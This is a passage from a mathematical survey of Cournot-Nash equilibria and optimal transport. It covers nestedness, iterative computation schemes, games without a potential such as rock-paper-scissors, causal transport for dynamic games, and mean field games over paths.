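where the integral runs over the curve of types who choose y. The fraction is the width of the band between neighbouring curves, per unit of y. Together with ℓ + f′(ν)ν′ = 0, this gives a second-order differential equation for ℓ. At the lowest action ℓ equals the largest value of ∂c/∂y over all types, and at the highest action it equals the smallest. Without nestedness, the players who choose y may fill only part of the curve. Which part depends on the price ψ at every other action, so the equation is no longer local.

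### Knowing in advance that the solution is nested

To use the differential equation, we must know that the model is nested before we know ν. Nenna and Pass prove that the model is nested for several kinds of functional.

For crowding with one-dimensional actions, they assume that the cost f is increasing and satisfies the Inada condition from the previous section. The price ψ cannot change faster than c does, and this bounds the equilibrium density from below. With logarithmic crowding and actions between 0 and ȳ, the bound is

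ν(y) ≥ L e^(−Ly) / ( e^(Lȳ) − 1 ),

where L is the most that c can change per unit of y. Every minimiser is nested if this bound exceeds the minimal mass difference per unit of y.

The test is conservative. For the consumers above, L = 2, and the bound guarantees a density of only 0.04 at the highest quality, well below the required ⅓, although the actual density is 1.54. Nenna and Pass apply the test to types spread evenly over a quarter disc, with actions on an arc of angle ȳ and c(x,y) = −x₁ cos y − x₂ sin y. The test proves nestedness for ȳ up to about 0.61, and a partly numerical refinement extends this to 0.66. For the full quarter circle, ȳ = π/2, the solution is uniform and only just nested, because all the lines meet at the corner of the quarter disc. Nenna and Pass do not know whether nestedness holds for every angle between 0.66 and π/2.

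For geography and company costs, actions may have any dimension below m. Nestedness then means that if an action satisfies the first-order condition ∇ᵧc = ∇ψ for some type, players of that type choose it. Nenna and Pass assume that c(x,y) + v(y) + k(y,z) is uniformly convex in y for all x and z, and that it does not decrease in the outward direction at the edge of the action set. A player's individual cost is an average of these functions over z, so it is also uniformly convex and has only one stationary point. Every minimiser is therefore nested, and so is every other equilibrium, because the proof uses only the equilibrium condition. The proof also shows that the optimal map is smooth, and that the actions in use form a connected set if the types do.

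E can also be the cost of transport to a second population, such as sellers. V[ν] is then the price of each quality, and sellers receive what buyers pay. Nenna and Pass solve an example with buyers spread evenly over the unit square and sellers over the unit interval, whose costs are ½x₁y² − x₂y and −xy + ½y². For each y, they look for the share N(y) at which the buyers' and sellers' levels add up to zero. At low qualities the levels are ½y − N and y − N, so N(y) = ¾y. This holds up to y = 4/5, where the buyers' line reaches the top right corner of the square. Beyond that,

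N(y) = √(4y − y²) − 1,

which reaches 1 at y = 2. The buyers' lines do not cross, so this is the solution. Up to y = 4/5, the price of quality y is y²/8 plus a constant.

### Two iterative schemes

For logarithmic crowding, we can alternate between the two equations. Given ν, we find the levels ℓ from the shares N, and then replace ν with a density proportional to exp(−∫ℓ dy). If we start the consumer example from an even spread, the density at quality 0 goes from 1 to 0.759 and then to 0.799, while the exact value is 0.793. Each round reduces the error to about a sixth of its previous size.

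Blanchet and Carlier proposed this scheme for one-dimensional types but did not prove that it converges. Nenna and Pass prove convergence for types of any dimension. They measure the distance between two distributions by ∫ |ℓ₀ − ℓ₁| dy and show that each round shrinks this distance by at least a fixed factor if the interval of actions is short enough. The density of types must be bounded above and below, and a curve may be short only if it cuts off few types. If the minimiser is also nested, the scheme converges to it from any starting point.

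Nenna and Pass ran the scheme on the quarter disc with ȳ = π/6 ≈ 0.52 and a geography cost 10(y − 0.1)². They cite the limit of 0.61 to justify nestedness, but that limit is for a travel cost half as large and no geography cost. Still, the curves they plot for the final solution do not cross.

For company and geography costs without crowding, Nenna and Pass use best replies, as in the two-town game. They prove that best replies converge to the only equilibrium if types are not too concentrated and a change in ν has a small enough effect on players' marginal costs. Their condition is stricter than necessary. Take types spread evenly over a unit square, actions in [0,1], travel cost ½(y − x₁)² and company cost a(y − z)². If the average action is M, the best reply is (x₁ + 2aM)/(1 + 2a). Each round multiplies the error in M by 2a/(1 + 2a), so best replies converge for every positive a, but the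 theorem requires a < ½.

### When types have fewer dimensions than actions

The opposite case is the previous section's example of a population that lives along a highway but can travel anywhere in the plane. The crowding cost is then convex along only some generalised geodesics. Suppose the highway is straight and destinations fill a strip centred on it. If each person's destination moves to its mirror image across the highway, the distribution is the same at the end as at the start, but halfway through, every destination is on the highway and the crowding cost is infinite.

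To exclude such paths, Nenna and Pass define a distance based on the fixed distribution μ:

W_μ²(ν₀,ν₁) = min ∫ |y₀ − y₁|² dγ(x,y₀,y₁).

The minimum is over joint distributions γ of homes, old destinations and new destinations for which both sets of journeys are optimal. If everyone has the same home, W_μ is the ordinary transport distance W₂. If μ has a density, W_μ is the mean-square distance between the two optimal maps. For a highway, we take the squared W₂ distance between the old and new destinations of the people at each home, then average over homes. When the highway is straight, this gives a metric that earlier researchers introduced to compare the shapes of plant roots.

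The shortest paths for this distance are generalised geodesics, so the travel, geography and company terms are convex along them under the same conditions as before. Crowding is also convex if F(0) = 0 and F satisfies McCann's condition for the dimension of the space of actions. Nenna and Pass prove this when homes have a density along a smooth curve or surface and both action distributions have densities. Along these paths, an optimal map rearranges the people at each home, so they do not pass through one another, whereas in the mirror example they do.

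J therefore has at most one minimiser, however strongly players prefer actions that others also choose. If the action set is bounded and convex and k is smooth, the previous section's proof that equilibria are minimisers also works along these paths, so all equilibria have the same action distribution.

### Finitely many actions

Computers usually replace an interval of actions by a finite list, and the definition of nestedness above does not apply to a list. Abdul Halim, Omarov and Pass (2025), in *Semi-discrete multi-to-one dimensional variational problems*, study games in which types are still continuous but there are only N actions, y₁ to y_N. The curves are now the boundaries between players who choose neighbouring actions. On the boundary between yᵢ and yᵢ₊₁,

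c(x,yᵢ₊₁) − c(x,yᵢ) = ψᵢ₊₁ − ψᵢ.

The model is discretely nested if successive boundaries do not cross. Each group of players then borders only the groups that choose the next higher or lower action.

With strictly increasing crowding costs, there is exactly one equilibrium. Abdul Halim and colleagues give a test for whether it is nested, like the one for continuous actions. In their example, visitors choose among national parks. Park i has scenery yᵢ = i/N and facilities yᵢ²/A, and visitors differ in how much they value each. With logarithmic crowding costs, the equilibrium is nested if A > e² ≈ 7.4, which means that facilities do not improve too steeply with scenery.

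Nestedness lets one compute the equilibrium one action at a time. Suppose the consumers above can choose only qualities 0, ½ and 1, and the crowding cost is the logarithm of the share νᵢ who choose quality i. The same area calculation as before gives

log(ν₂/ν₁) = ¾ν₁ and log(ν₃/ν₂) = ¾(ν₁ + ν₂).

If we guess ν₁ = 0.2, the other shares are 0.232 and 0.321, so the three add up to 0.753, which is less than the required 1. If we guess ν₁ = 0.3, the total is 1.3, which is too much. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two guesses leads to shares of about 25, 30 and 45 per cent. Abdul Halim and colleagues prove that this method converges whenever the equilibrium is discretely nested. Unlike the entropic method, it does not add noise to players' choices.

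They compare the new method with Newton's method, which adjusts all the prices at once. On one test curve with evenly spread types, the new method took about twenty times as long as Newton's for 12 actions, but little more than a third as long for 192. When types were unevenly spread, the standard Newton method failed in almost every test. A damped version did better but still failed in many cases.

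Whether an equilibrium is nested can depend on how finely one divides the actions. When types were unevenly spread and actions lay on a parabola, Abdul Halim and colleagues found nested equilibria for up to 96 actions, but the equilibrium for 192 was not nested. When actions lay on an arc of a circle, the same uneven spread of types made the equilibrium non-nested with only three actions.

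## Interactions that are not symmetric: equilibria with nothing to minimise

In the games so far, a player at y and a player at z impose the same cost on each other, so k(y,z) = k(z,y). Many interactions are one-sided. For example, people who play music on a beach bother those who came to read, but the readers don't bother them. A game with one-sided interactions may have no potential, and then we have to find its equilibria in other ways.

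### When an interaction energy exists

As noted earlier, differentiating the energy ½∬ k dν dν returns only k_sym(y,z), the symmetric part of k, which is the average of k(y,z) and k(z,y). In their 2012 paper, Blanchet and Carlier state that V can come from an energy only if k is symmetric. The exact condition is weaker: k has to be symmetric up to terms that depend on y alone or on z alone,

k(y,z) = s(y,z) + a(y) + b(z), with s symmetric.

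The term a(y) acts as a geography cost, and its energy is ∫ a dν. The term b(z) adds the same amount to the cost of every action, so it changes nobody's choice. On the beach, let y = 1 mean playing music and y = 0 reading. Only a reader who meets someone playing music has a cost, so k(y,z) = (1 − y)z = z − yz. This is not symmetric, but z is a b(z) term and can be dropped. The remaining term, −yz, is symmetric and gives the game the energy −½p², where p is the share of people who play music.

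To see that no other k will do, suppose that an energy E exists. Let the whole population move from action y to action z along the mixtures of the two, then from z to a third action w, and from w back to y. If one adds up the cost differences along the way, E changes by half of

[k(z,y) − k(y,z)] + [k(w,z) − k(z,w)] + [k(y,w) − k(w,y)].

The population is back where it started, so this sum must be zero for any three actions. Conversely, if the sum is always zero, fix an action w and let h(y) = k(y,w) − k(w,y). Then k(y,z) − k(z,y) = h(y) − h(z), so k equals its symmetric part plus ½h(y) − ½h(z), which is the form required. With only two actions the sum is always zero, so there is always an energy.

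Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, prove the general condition for an energy to exist when there are finitely many actions: the derivatives of V must be symmetric in all directions that keep the number of players fixed. Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, prove a condition for continuous actions. For smooth pairwise costs on a line, it requires ∂²k/∂y∂z to be unchanged when y and z are swapped. Terms in y or z alone don't affect this derivative. Any quadratic k on a line meets the condition, because its mixed derivative is constant. When an energy exists, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, construct it by integrating V along the mixtures from a fixed distribution to ν.

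If the interaction is only slightly asymmetric, minimising still gives an approximate equilibrium. Suppose that k(y,z) and k(z,y) never differ by more than δ, and that ν minimises the J built from k_sym. Each player's action is then optimal for her when the interaction cost is computed from k_sym. The part of V that k_sym omits lies between −δ/2 and δ/2 for every action, so nobody can gain more than δ by deviating. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) develops this idea for finitely many players. A function is an α-potential if, whenever a single player deviates, the change in the function matches the change in her own cost to within α. The asymmetry of the second derivatives determines how large α has to be.

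### Rock-paper-scissors in a large population

Magnino and colleagues' example of a game without a potential is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that each player chooses one of the three and meets the rest of the population at random. A defeat costs her 1, a victory earns her 1, and there is no cost that depends on her type. If shares r, p and s choose rock, paper and scissors, the costs are

p − s for rock, s − r for paper, and r − p for scissors.

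Rock-paper-scissors has no energy. If everyone moved from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock, an energy would have to fall by 1 at each step. It would end 3 lower than it started, which is impossible because everyone is playing rock again.

It does have an equilibrium, in which one third of the population plays each action and all three actions cost zero. This equilibrium is unique. One player's win is another's loss, so the average cost is always zero. In equilibrium everyone has the lowest available cost, so that cost must also be zero. None of the three costs is then negative, which means that p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, so the shares are equal.

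The symmetric part of k is zero, because k(y,z) = −k(z,y). The symmetrised energy is zero for every distribution, so every distribution minimises it. In one of these minimisers everybody plays rock, although each player could gain 1 by switching to paper. The bound in terms of δ does not help here because δ is 2, the largest possible difference in cost.

Repeatedly playing the best reply does not lead to the equilibrium either. If everyone expects rock, they all play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo recall that fictitious play, in which players reply to the average of past rounds, does converge in zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors.

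In their paper on games without a potential, Blanchet and Carlier replace the minimisation with several other methods, which differ in what they deliver:

| Method | Proves existence | Proves uniqueness | Computes the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mas-Colell's fixed point | Yes, without local crowding | No | No |
| Minimisation followed by a fixed point | Yes, with local crowding | No | Not reliably |
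| Lasry and Lions's monotonicity | No | Yes, for the action distribution | No |
| Best replies with quadratic travel cost | Yes, if interaction is weak | Yes, if interaction is weak | Yes, if interaction is weak |
| Differential equation on a line | No | No | Yes, in simulations |

### Mas-Colell's fixed point

The fixed-point proof mentioned earlier, which goes back to *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, works as follows. Let K be the set of couplings whose marginal on types is μ. Take a coupling γ in K with action distribution ν, and let φ_ν(x) be the lowest cost that a player of type x can reach given ν. Now let F(γ) be the set of couplings θ in K for which

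∫ ( C(x,y,ν) − φ_ν(x) ) dθ(x,y) = 0,

where C(x,y,ν) is the individual cost. The integrand is never negative, so the equation means that almost everyone in θ has a best reply to ν. An equilibrium is a γ that belongs to F(γ).

Ky Fan's theorem guarantees that such a γ exists under three conditions. First, K must be convex and compact, as it is when the spaces of types and actions are compact. Second, each F(γ) must be non-empty and convex. It is non-empty because every type has a best action, and convex because the equation is linear in θ. Third, the graph of F must be closed, meaning that if γₙ tends to γ, θₙ tends to θ, and every θₙ is in F(γₙ), then θ is in F(γ). This holds if the costs C(x,y,νₙ) converge uniformly to C(x,y,ν).

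In rock-paper-scissors, F maps "everyone plays rock" to "everyone plays paper". When equal shares of players choose each action, all actions cost the same, so every distribution is a best reply, including equal shares. The theorem has to allow for sets of replies because a rule that picks one best reply to each distribution may have no fixed point.

The earlier example of striped populations showed that local crowding prevents uniform convergence, so a limit of best replies may not be a best reply to the limiting distribution. Suppose that people choose places on a road of length one and care only about stopping where the density is low. Let the density be 0.8 everywhere on the right half, and let the left half consist of narrow stripes of equal width with densities alternating between 0 and 2.4. The best reply is to go to the empty stripes on the left, however narrow they are. As the stripes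 narrow, the distribution converges weakly to one with density 1.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The best reply to that distribution is to go to the right.

*On Cournot-Nash equilibrium distributions for games with a nonmetrizable action space* (Khan, 1989) extends the theorem to payoffs that are only upper semicontinuous. These correspond to lower semicontinuous costs, so the extension still does not cover local crowding. *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games* (2017) adapts Mas-Colell's argument to games with constraints on players' actions.

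### Minimising with the interaction held fixed

Blanchet and Carlier deal with crowding by minimisation and use a fixed-point theorem only for the rest. They write

V[ν](y) = f(ν(y)) + I[ν](y),

where I[ν] is a continuous function of y that changes continuously, in the uniform sense, when ν changes weakly. It can be ∫ k(y,z) dν(z) for any continuous k, symmetric or not, or a similar cost that arises among several players at a time. The proof then has three steps:

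1. Take an action distribution ν and hold the interaction cost fixed at I[ν]. This cost now acts like geography. Minimise W_c(μ,θ) + ∫ F(θ(y)) dy + ∫ I[ν] dθ over all action distributions θ. The crowding term is strictly convex, the transport term is convex and the last term is linear, so there is exactly one minimiser. Call it G(ν).
2. Show that G has a fixed point. If f grows like a power of the density, as in the earlier existence theorem, the same bound on ∫ θᵖ dy, with p > 1, holds for every G(ν). The distributions that satisfy this bound form a convex set that is compact for weak convergence, and G is continuous on it. Schauder's theorem states that a continuous map from such a set to itself has a fixed point.
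3. Check that a fixed point is an equilibrium. When θ = ν, the first-order condition for the minimum is the equilibrium condition.

The proof does not show that repeating the first step leads to the fixed point. To test this, add a crowding cost to rock-paper-scissors equal to the share of players who choose the same action, and charge everyone who plays rock a fee of 0.3. V is now strictly monotone, so the equilibrium is unique. It has 28.3 per cent of players on rock, 28.3 per cent on paper and 43.3 per cent on scissors, and each action costs 0.433. (Minimising the symmetrised energy would instead give 13.3, 43.3 and 43.3 per cent. Paper would then cost 0.733 and scissors only 0.133.)

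For this game, G gives each action a share equal to a constant minus the action's fee and its interaction cost. Near the equilibrium, each application of G multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by √3, about 1.73, so the shares spiral outwards. If the population moves only a quarter of the way from ν to G(ν) in each round, each round multiplies the deviation by about 0.87, so it shrinks. Full steps also converge if crowding is strong enough. When the crowding cost is β times the share, each full step multiplies the deviation by √3/β, so the iteration converges when β is greater than √3.

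The linearised scheme for the doctors was the same iteration with noise. For squared distances, no step of the scheme ever raised the objective, but when interactions are not symmetric there is no such objective.

### Best replies under quadratic travel cost

If interactions are weak enough, repeatedly taking best replies converges to an equilibrium, which proves that one exists and is unique. However, this usually requires a continuum of actions. Magnino and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, a best reply that is always unique and varies continuously with the population must be the same for every population. A player has only finitely many rules to choose from and cannot move continuously from one to another.

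Blanchet and Carlier therefore take types and actions from bounded convex regions of ordinary space, with travel cost ½|x − y|². They assume that V[ν] is smooth and convex in y for every ν and that nobody's best action lies on the edge of the region. If a player who lives at x expects ν, her best action y solves

y + ∇V[ν](y) = x.

Let B(ν) be the distribution of these best actions. An equilibrium is a ν with B(ν) = ν. To find out how much B(ν) changes when players expect ν₂ instead of ν₁, Blanchet and Carlier use four constants:

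- λ > 0 is a lower bound on the curvature of V[ν]. If a player's marginal cost changes by g, her best action moves by at most g/(1 + λ), where the 1 is the curvature of the travel cost.
- C measures how strongly marginal costs depend on what others do. It satisfies ∫ |∇V[ν₁](y) − ∇V[ν₂](y)| dy ≤ C W₁(ν₁,ν₂), where W₁ is the least average distance that people have to move to turn ν₁ into ν₂.
- M is an upper bound on the determinant of I + D²V[ν], where I is here the identity matrix. This determinant is the factor by which best replies are more densely packed than the homes they come from.
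- ‖μ‖ is the highest density of homes, so best replies have a density of at most M‖μ‖. This density matters because C treats all places equally, whereas a change in marginal cost moves only the people who are there.

Together these give

W₁(B(ν₁),B(ν₂)) ≤ MC‖μ‖/(1 + λ) · W₁(ν₁,ν₂).

If MC‖μ‖ < 1 + λ, each round of best replies shrinks the distance between any two distributions by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one equilibrium, and repeated best replies converge to it from any starting point. The condition holds, for example, when V[ν] is the sum of a smooth geography cost whose curvature has a positive lower bound and an interaction cost ε ∫ k(y,z) dν(z), where k is twice continuously differentiable and ε is small enough. The function k need not be symmetric.

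We can work out the constants for a continuous relative of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that homes fill a disc evenly, players choose points in the same disc, and

V[ν](y) = ½λ|y|² + ε y·Rm,

where m is the average action and R turns it anticlockwise by a quarter of a circle about the centre. If the average action is east of the centre, costs rise towards the north and everyone shifts south. If it is south of the centre, everyone shifts west. There is no energy, because y·Rz changes sign when y and z change places.

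The best reply of a player who lives at x is (x − εRm)/(1 + λ). Each round therefore rotates the average action by a quarter of a circle and multiplies its distance from the centre by ε/(1 + λ). Here M = (1 + λ)² and C‖μ‖ = ε, so the theorem requires ε(1 + λ) < 1. With λ = 1, this means ε < ½. But even with ε = 0.9, the distance falls to 45 per cent of its previous value each round, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

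Blanchet and Carlier also simulate best replies in the plane. Their geography cost is (y₁ − 0.6)² + (y₂ − 0.7)², and the interaction is |y − z|⁴ with ε = 1/10.

### A differential equation on a line

For logarithmic crowding on the interval from 0 to 1, the section on games on a line gave an equation for the map T from homes to actions. If φ(x) is the lowest cost that a player living at x can reach, the equation is

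T′(x) = μ(x) exp( c(x,T(x)) + ∫ k(T(x),T(x′)) dμ(x′) − φ(x) ).

Here φ′(x) = ∂ₓc(x,T(x)), as in the argument for purity. The derivation uses only the players' best replies and no energy, so the equation holds for any continuous k.

To solve it, Blanchet and Carlier insert a guess for T on the right-hand side, including the formula for φ′, and integrate to get the next guess. They choose φ(0) so that T(1) = 1. The right-hand side is always positive, so every guess is increasing. In their simulation, homes are evenly spread, the travel cost is |x − y|^2.2/2.2 and the interaction is

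k(y,z) = 2|3y/2 − z|^1.2.

Each player would thus like to stop at two thirds of everyone else's distance from the start of the road, which they can all do only if they all stop at the start. This game has no energy, because the sum of k around a cycle of actions depends on the direction. For the actions 0, ½ and 1, k(0,½) + k(½,1) + k(1,0) is about 4.50, while the sum in the opposite direction is about 5.42. The iterates still converge in the simulation, although Blanchet and Carlier give no theorem that guarantees it.

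If the crowding cost is a power of the density, f(s) = s^α with α ≥ 1, parts of the road may be empty and T may jump. Blanchet and Carlier then use the map S from actions back to homes, which is continuous. Each round starts from a density νₖ and has three steps:

1. Find the home Sₖ(y) of the person who stops at y by matching percentiles.
2. Compute the price ψₖ by integrating ∂c/∂y along the matched pairs.
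3. Set νₖ₊₁(y) equal to a constant minus ψₖ(y) − ∫ k(y,z) dνₖ(z), raised to the power 1/α, or to zero where this difference is negative. Choose the constant so that the total population is one.

The coast road from the first section is an easy test. If we start from an even spread, the first round gives ν(y) = 13/12 − (y − ½)², which is 1.083 in the middle and 0.833 at the ends. The exact values are 1.081 and 0.836.

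Blanchet and Carlier's simulations of this second algorithm use evenly spread homes, the travel cost |x − y|⁴/4 and the interaction a(3y − 2z − ½)², with a = 3 and a = 10. They describe the interaction with a = 10 as non-symmetric, but both games have an energy, since

a(3y − 2z − ½)² = 6a(y − z)² + 3a(y − ½)² − 2a(z − ½)².

The last term depends only on z, so it doesn't affect any player's choice. Players therefore behave as if they faced a symmetric cost of 6a(y − z)² for being apart and a geography cost of 3a(y − ½)² for being away from the middle. Both costs are convex, so by the uniqueness theorem for games on a line, each game has exactly one equilibrium, and it minimises J.

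## Players who act over time

So far, each player has known her type and chosen one action. A player who acts at several dates may learn her type only gradually, and she can't base an early action on something she will learn later. An optimal coupling can violate this restriction.

Beatrice Acciaio, Julio Backhoff-Veraguas and Junchao Jia studied such games in *Cournot-Nash equilibrium and optimal transport in a dynamic setting*. They give the example of couriers who make two deliveries. Before each delivery a courier picks up a parcel, either express or normal, and chooses a quick or a slow road. Her type is the pair of parcels and her action is the pair of roads. Taking the slow road with an express parcel costs her 0.5. Taking the slow road on the first delivery also delays the second, which costs her another 0.25 if the second parcel is express.

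Suppose that every first parcel is normal and half of the second parcels are express. Half of the couriers must take the slow road first, and all of them must take the quick road second. The ordinary optimal coupling gives the quick road on the first delivery to exactly those couriers whose second parcel will be express, so every courier's cost is zero. But the couriers choose their first road before they know what their second parcel will be. If the choice can't depend on the second parcel, half of those on the slow road will later receive an express parcel. A quarter of all couriers then incur a cost of 0.25, and the average cost is 1/16.

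### Causal transport

Let x = (x₁, …, x_T) be a player's types at dates 1 to T, and y = (y₁, …, y_T) her actions. A coupling π is causal if, for every date t,

π(y₁, …, y_t | x₁, …, x_T) = π(y₁, …, y_t | x₁, …, x_t).

In a causal coupling, among players with the same types up to date t, later types are independent of the actions taken so far. The causal transport cost COT(μ,ν) is the smallest average of c over causal couplings of μ and ν. It is never lower than W_c(μ,ν), and in the example it is 1/16 while W_c(μ,ν) is zero.

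The dual problem also changes. Besides the prices φ and ψ, it includes bets on a player's next type. The stakes may depend on her actions so far, but the bets must be fair given the types she has seen. If S(x,y) is the total outcome of the bets, the constraint is

φ(x) + ψ(y) + S(x,y) ≤ c(x,y).

S averages to zero over any causal coupling, so the prices still give a lower bound on the coupling's cost. For the couriers, let S be 0.125 if a courier takes the slow road first and then gets an express parcel, −0.125 if she takes the slow road first and then gets a normal parcel, and zero if she takes the quick road first. With φ = 0 and a price ψ of 0.125 for starting on the slow road, the two sides of the constraint are equal for every courier. The prices add up to 1/16, so no causal coupling can cost less than that.

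### The potential and its minimisers

In a dynamic Cournot-Nash equilibrium, the coupling π minimises the average of c(x,y) + V[ν](y) over all causal couplings with the given distribution of types, where ν is the distribution of actions in π itself. The potential is

J(ν) = COT(μ,ν) + E(ν).

Acciaio and colleagues prove that every minimiser of J, paired with an optimal causal coupling, is an equilibrium. If E is convex, every equilibrium also minimises J.

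Their proof uses no prices. A mixture of two causal couplings with the same distribution of types is causal, so COT(μ,ν) is convex in ν. If ν minimises J and ρ is any other action distribution, then

E(ν) − E((1 − ε)ν + ερ) ≤ COT(μ,(1 − ε)ν + ερ) − COT(μ,ν) ≤ ε( COT(μ,ρ) − COT(μ,ν) ).

Dividing by ε and letting it go to zero gives

COT(μ,ν) + ∫ V[ν] dν ≤ COT(μ,ρ) + ∫ V[ν] dρ,

which is the equilibrium condition. With a single date, this is a short proof for the static game as well.

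A minimiser exists if c is bounded below and lower semicontinuous and the crowding cost rises without limit as the density grows. For a game of attraction without crowding, a minimiser exists if k is continuous and non-negative and c is at least a positive constant times some power of the distance |x − y|. If E is strictly convex, all equilibria have the same action distribution.

In some games, the optimal causal coupling matches percentiles one date at a time. This happens when types at different dates are independent, and the cost at each date depends on that date's type and the actions so far and satisfies the single-crossing condition. A player at the 30th percentile of first types takes the action at the 30th percentile of first actions. At the second date, her new type determines her percentile among the second actions of players who took the same first action. If types also have a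 density, every equilibrium is pure.

### What the couriers do

In the full example, half of the first parcels are express, and a courier's second parcel is the same kind as her first with probability p. Her cost at each stage also includes a congestion term equal to the share of couriers on her road. Acciaio and colleagues computed the equilibria with an entropy term, but without that term we can find them by hand, because the costs of the two road choices add up.

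At the second stage, couriers with express parcels take the quick road and the others take the slow one, which divides them equally. At the first stage, let q be the share of couriers on the quick road, where the congestion cost is 2q − 1 higher than on the slow road. All couriers with an express first parcel take the quick road. For those with a normal first parcel, the expected cost of a delay on the slow road is (1 − p)/4, so they join the quick road until 2q − 1 = (1 − p)/4, which gives q = ½ + (1 − p)/8.

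If couriers knew both parcels from the start, those with a normal parcel followed by an express one would join the quick road until 2q − 1 = ¼, as long as p is at most ¾. For p = ½, the shares of each group that start on the quick road are:

| Parcels | Known from the start | Revealed one at a time | Computed with noise, known | Computed with noise, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express, express | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
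| Express, normal | 100% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| Normal, express | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Normal, normal | 0% | 12.5% | 8% | 25% |

The computed figures fit a noise level of ε = 0.1. (The printed cost table omits the delay cost of 0.25 for couriers with two express parcels, but the published results include it.)

Advance knowledge changes who takes the quick road, but at p = ½ it doesn't reduce the average cost, which is 0.5625 at the first stage with or without it. When couriers know their second parcel in advance, the average cost falls by 0.0625 for those whose first parcel is normal. It rises by 0.0625 for those whose first parcel is express, because the quick road is busier. Acciaio and colleagues report that total costs differ between the two equilibria, but in the game without noise the totals are equal for every p up to ¾.

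The energy in this game is not strictly convex, although they also describe it that way. It depends only on how many couriers use each road at each stage, so it is constant along some mixtures. Those numbers are still unique, and so is the total cost. Selfish choice does little harm here, since a planner would lower the average cost by at most 0.7 per cent (when p = 0) by sending half as many couriers with a normal first parcel onto the quick road.

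### Dynamic games without a potential

In *Dynamic Cournot-Nash equilibrium*, Backhoff-Veraguas and Zhang (2022) drop the assumptions that the game has a potential and that costs are separable. They use a fixed-point theorem, as Mas-Colell did for static games. The theorem applies because causal couplings with a given distribution of types form a convex set, and limits of causal couplings are causal. Costs must be bounded and continuous for each ν and change uniformly as ν changes, which again excludes local crowding. A monotonicity condition like that of Lasry and Lions makes the equilibrium unique. For a narrower class of costs, they construct best replies backwards from the last date and prove that repeated best replies converge.

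They apply this to traders who sell their holdings over time and lower the price by selling. The game has no potential. A simple version with two dates makes the reason visible. Suppose that each sale permanently lowers the price. If one trader sells y₁ and y₂ and another sells z₁ and z₂, the first loses an amount proportional to

k(y,z) = y₁z₁ + y₂(z₁ + z₂).

A sale hurts those who sell later but doesn't affect those who have already sold. In the previous section's test for an energy, going from selling one unit early to selling one unit late, then to selling nothing, and back to the start gives 1 instead of zero.

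### Choosing a whole path

In many mean field games, a player's action is her entire path through space. Filippo Santambrogio and Woojoo Shim proposed a model of this kind for crowds, in which people prefer to walk at the same velocity as those near them. A person who follows the path y pays

∫₀ᵀ ( (δ/2)|y′(t)|² + (λ/2) ∫ η(y(t) − z(t)) |y′(t) − z′(t)|² dν(z) ) dt + Ψ(y(T)),

where ν is the distribution of everybody's paths, η gives more weight to people nearby, and Ψ is a cost for the place where she ends up.

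Machado and colleagues turn this into a Cournot-Nash game by taking a person's starting point as her type x and her path as her action y. The cost c(x,y) is zero if y starts at x and infinite otherwise. W_c(μ,ν) is then zero if the starting points of the paths in ν have distribution μ, and infinite otherwise. Minimising J therefore means minimising the energy E over the path distributions ν that meet this condition.

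Blanchet and Carlier's original proof doesn't cover this game, because the Kantorovich potentials are far from unique. For any function φ of the starting point, φ(x) and ψ(y) = −φ(y(0)) are optimal potentials. Defining J on couplings avoids this problem. In equilibrium, φ(x) is the lowest cost of any path starting at x, which control theorists call the value function.

The energy need not be convex. Suppose that everyone starts at 0 on a line and must reach an exit at −1 or 1 at time one, and that η = 1 everywhere. Everybody walks at constant speed, so if a share p goes right, the costs are

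δ/2 + 2λ(1 − p) for going right and δ/2 + 2λp for going left.

The energy is δ/2 + 2λp(1 − p), which is concave. As in the two-town game with strong attraction, everyone may go to the same exit, or the crowd may split evenly. The even split is an equilibrium but maximises the energy.

In *A variational mean field game of controls with free final time* (Mazanti, Pfeiffer and Sadeghi Arjmand, 2026), people leave as soon as they reach a target, such as the exit of a metro station. Two people affect each other until the first of them leaves, so the interaction is still symmetric and the game still has a potential. The critical points of the potential are exactly the equilibria, and at least one exists. The potential is not convex in general, and the paper leaves open when the equilibrium is unique.

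### Averaging two sets of paths

Displacement convexity can rule out such multiple equilibria. *Global well-posedness of master equations* (Gangbo and Mészáros, 2020) studies games in which players move through space without noise. At each moment, a player at q with velocity v incurs a cost L(q,v) and a cost f(q,σ), where σ is the distribution of all players. Each player also incurs a final cost that depends on the distribution. Both f and this final cost come from energies, F and U.

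Label the players by ω and let X(ω,t) be the position of player ω at time t. If each player starts from a given place, the potential is

∫₀ᵀ ( ∫ L(X,X′) dω + F(σ_t) ) dt + U(σ_T),

where σ_t is the distribution of X(·,t). To average two plans, let each player follow the average of her two paths. The potential is convex along such averages if F and U are displacement convex and L is convex in position and velocity together. It is strictly convex under Gangbo and Mészáros's assumptions.

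In equilibrium, no player can reduce her cost to first order by changing her path slightly. Together, these conditions mean that the derivative of the potential with respect to X is zero. Since the potential is convex in X, the equilibrium minimises it. X serves the same purpose here as the quantile functions did for static games on a line. Gangbo and Mészáros also show that displacement convexity of F makes f(q,σ) convex in q over the places that players occupy, which helps to make each player's own problem convex.

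Their main theorem is that, under further smoothness conditions, the master equation has exactly one classical solution, however long the game lasts. This is a differential equation for the lowest cost a player can achieve, as a function of the time left, her position and the distribution of the others. Earlier results that did not assume Lasry and Lions's monotonicity generally covered only short games. The theorem requires smooth energies, so it excludes costs that depend on the density at a point.

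### Where one condition holds and the other fails

For quadratic costs we can compare the two conditions directly. Take the geography cost ½by² with b ≥ 0, and the company cost a(y − z)², where a may be negative if players want to be apart. If m is the players' average position, the energy is

½bm² + (½b + a)·Var(ν) = (½b + a) ∫ y² dν − am².

When players move at constant speed, m is linear in time and the variance is a convex function of time. The first expression is therefore convex along all such paths exactly when a ≥ −b/2. Along mixtures, m and ∫ y² dν are both linear, so the second expression is convex exactly when a ≤ 0, which is also when the game is monotone.

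| Strength of attraction, a | Monotone | Displacement convex |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | No | Yes |
| From −b/2 to 0 | Yes | Yes |
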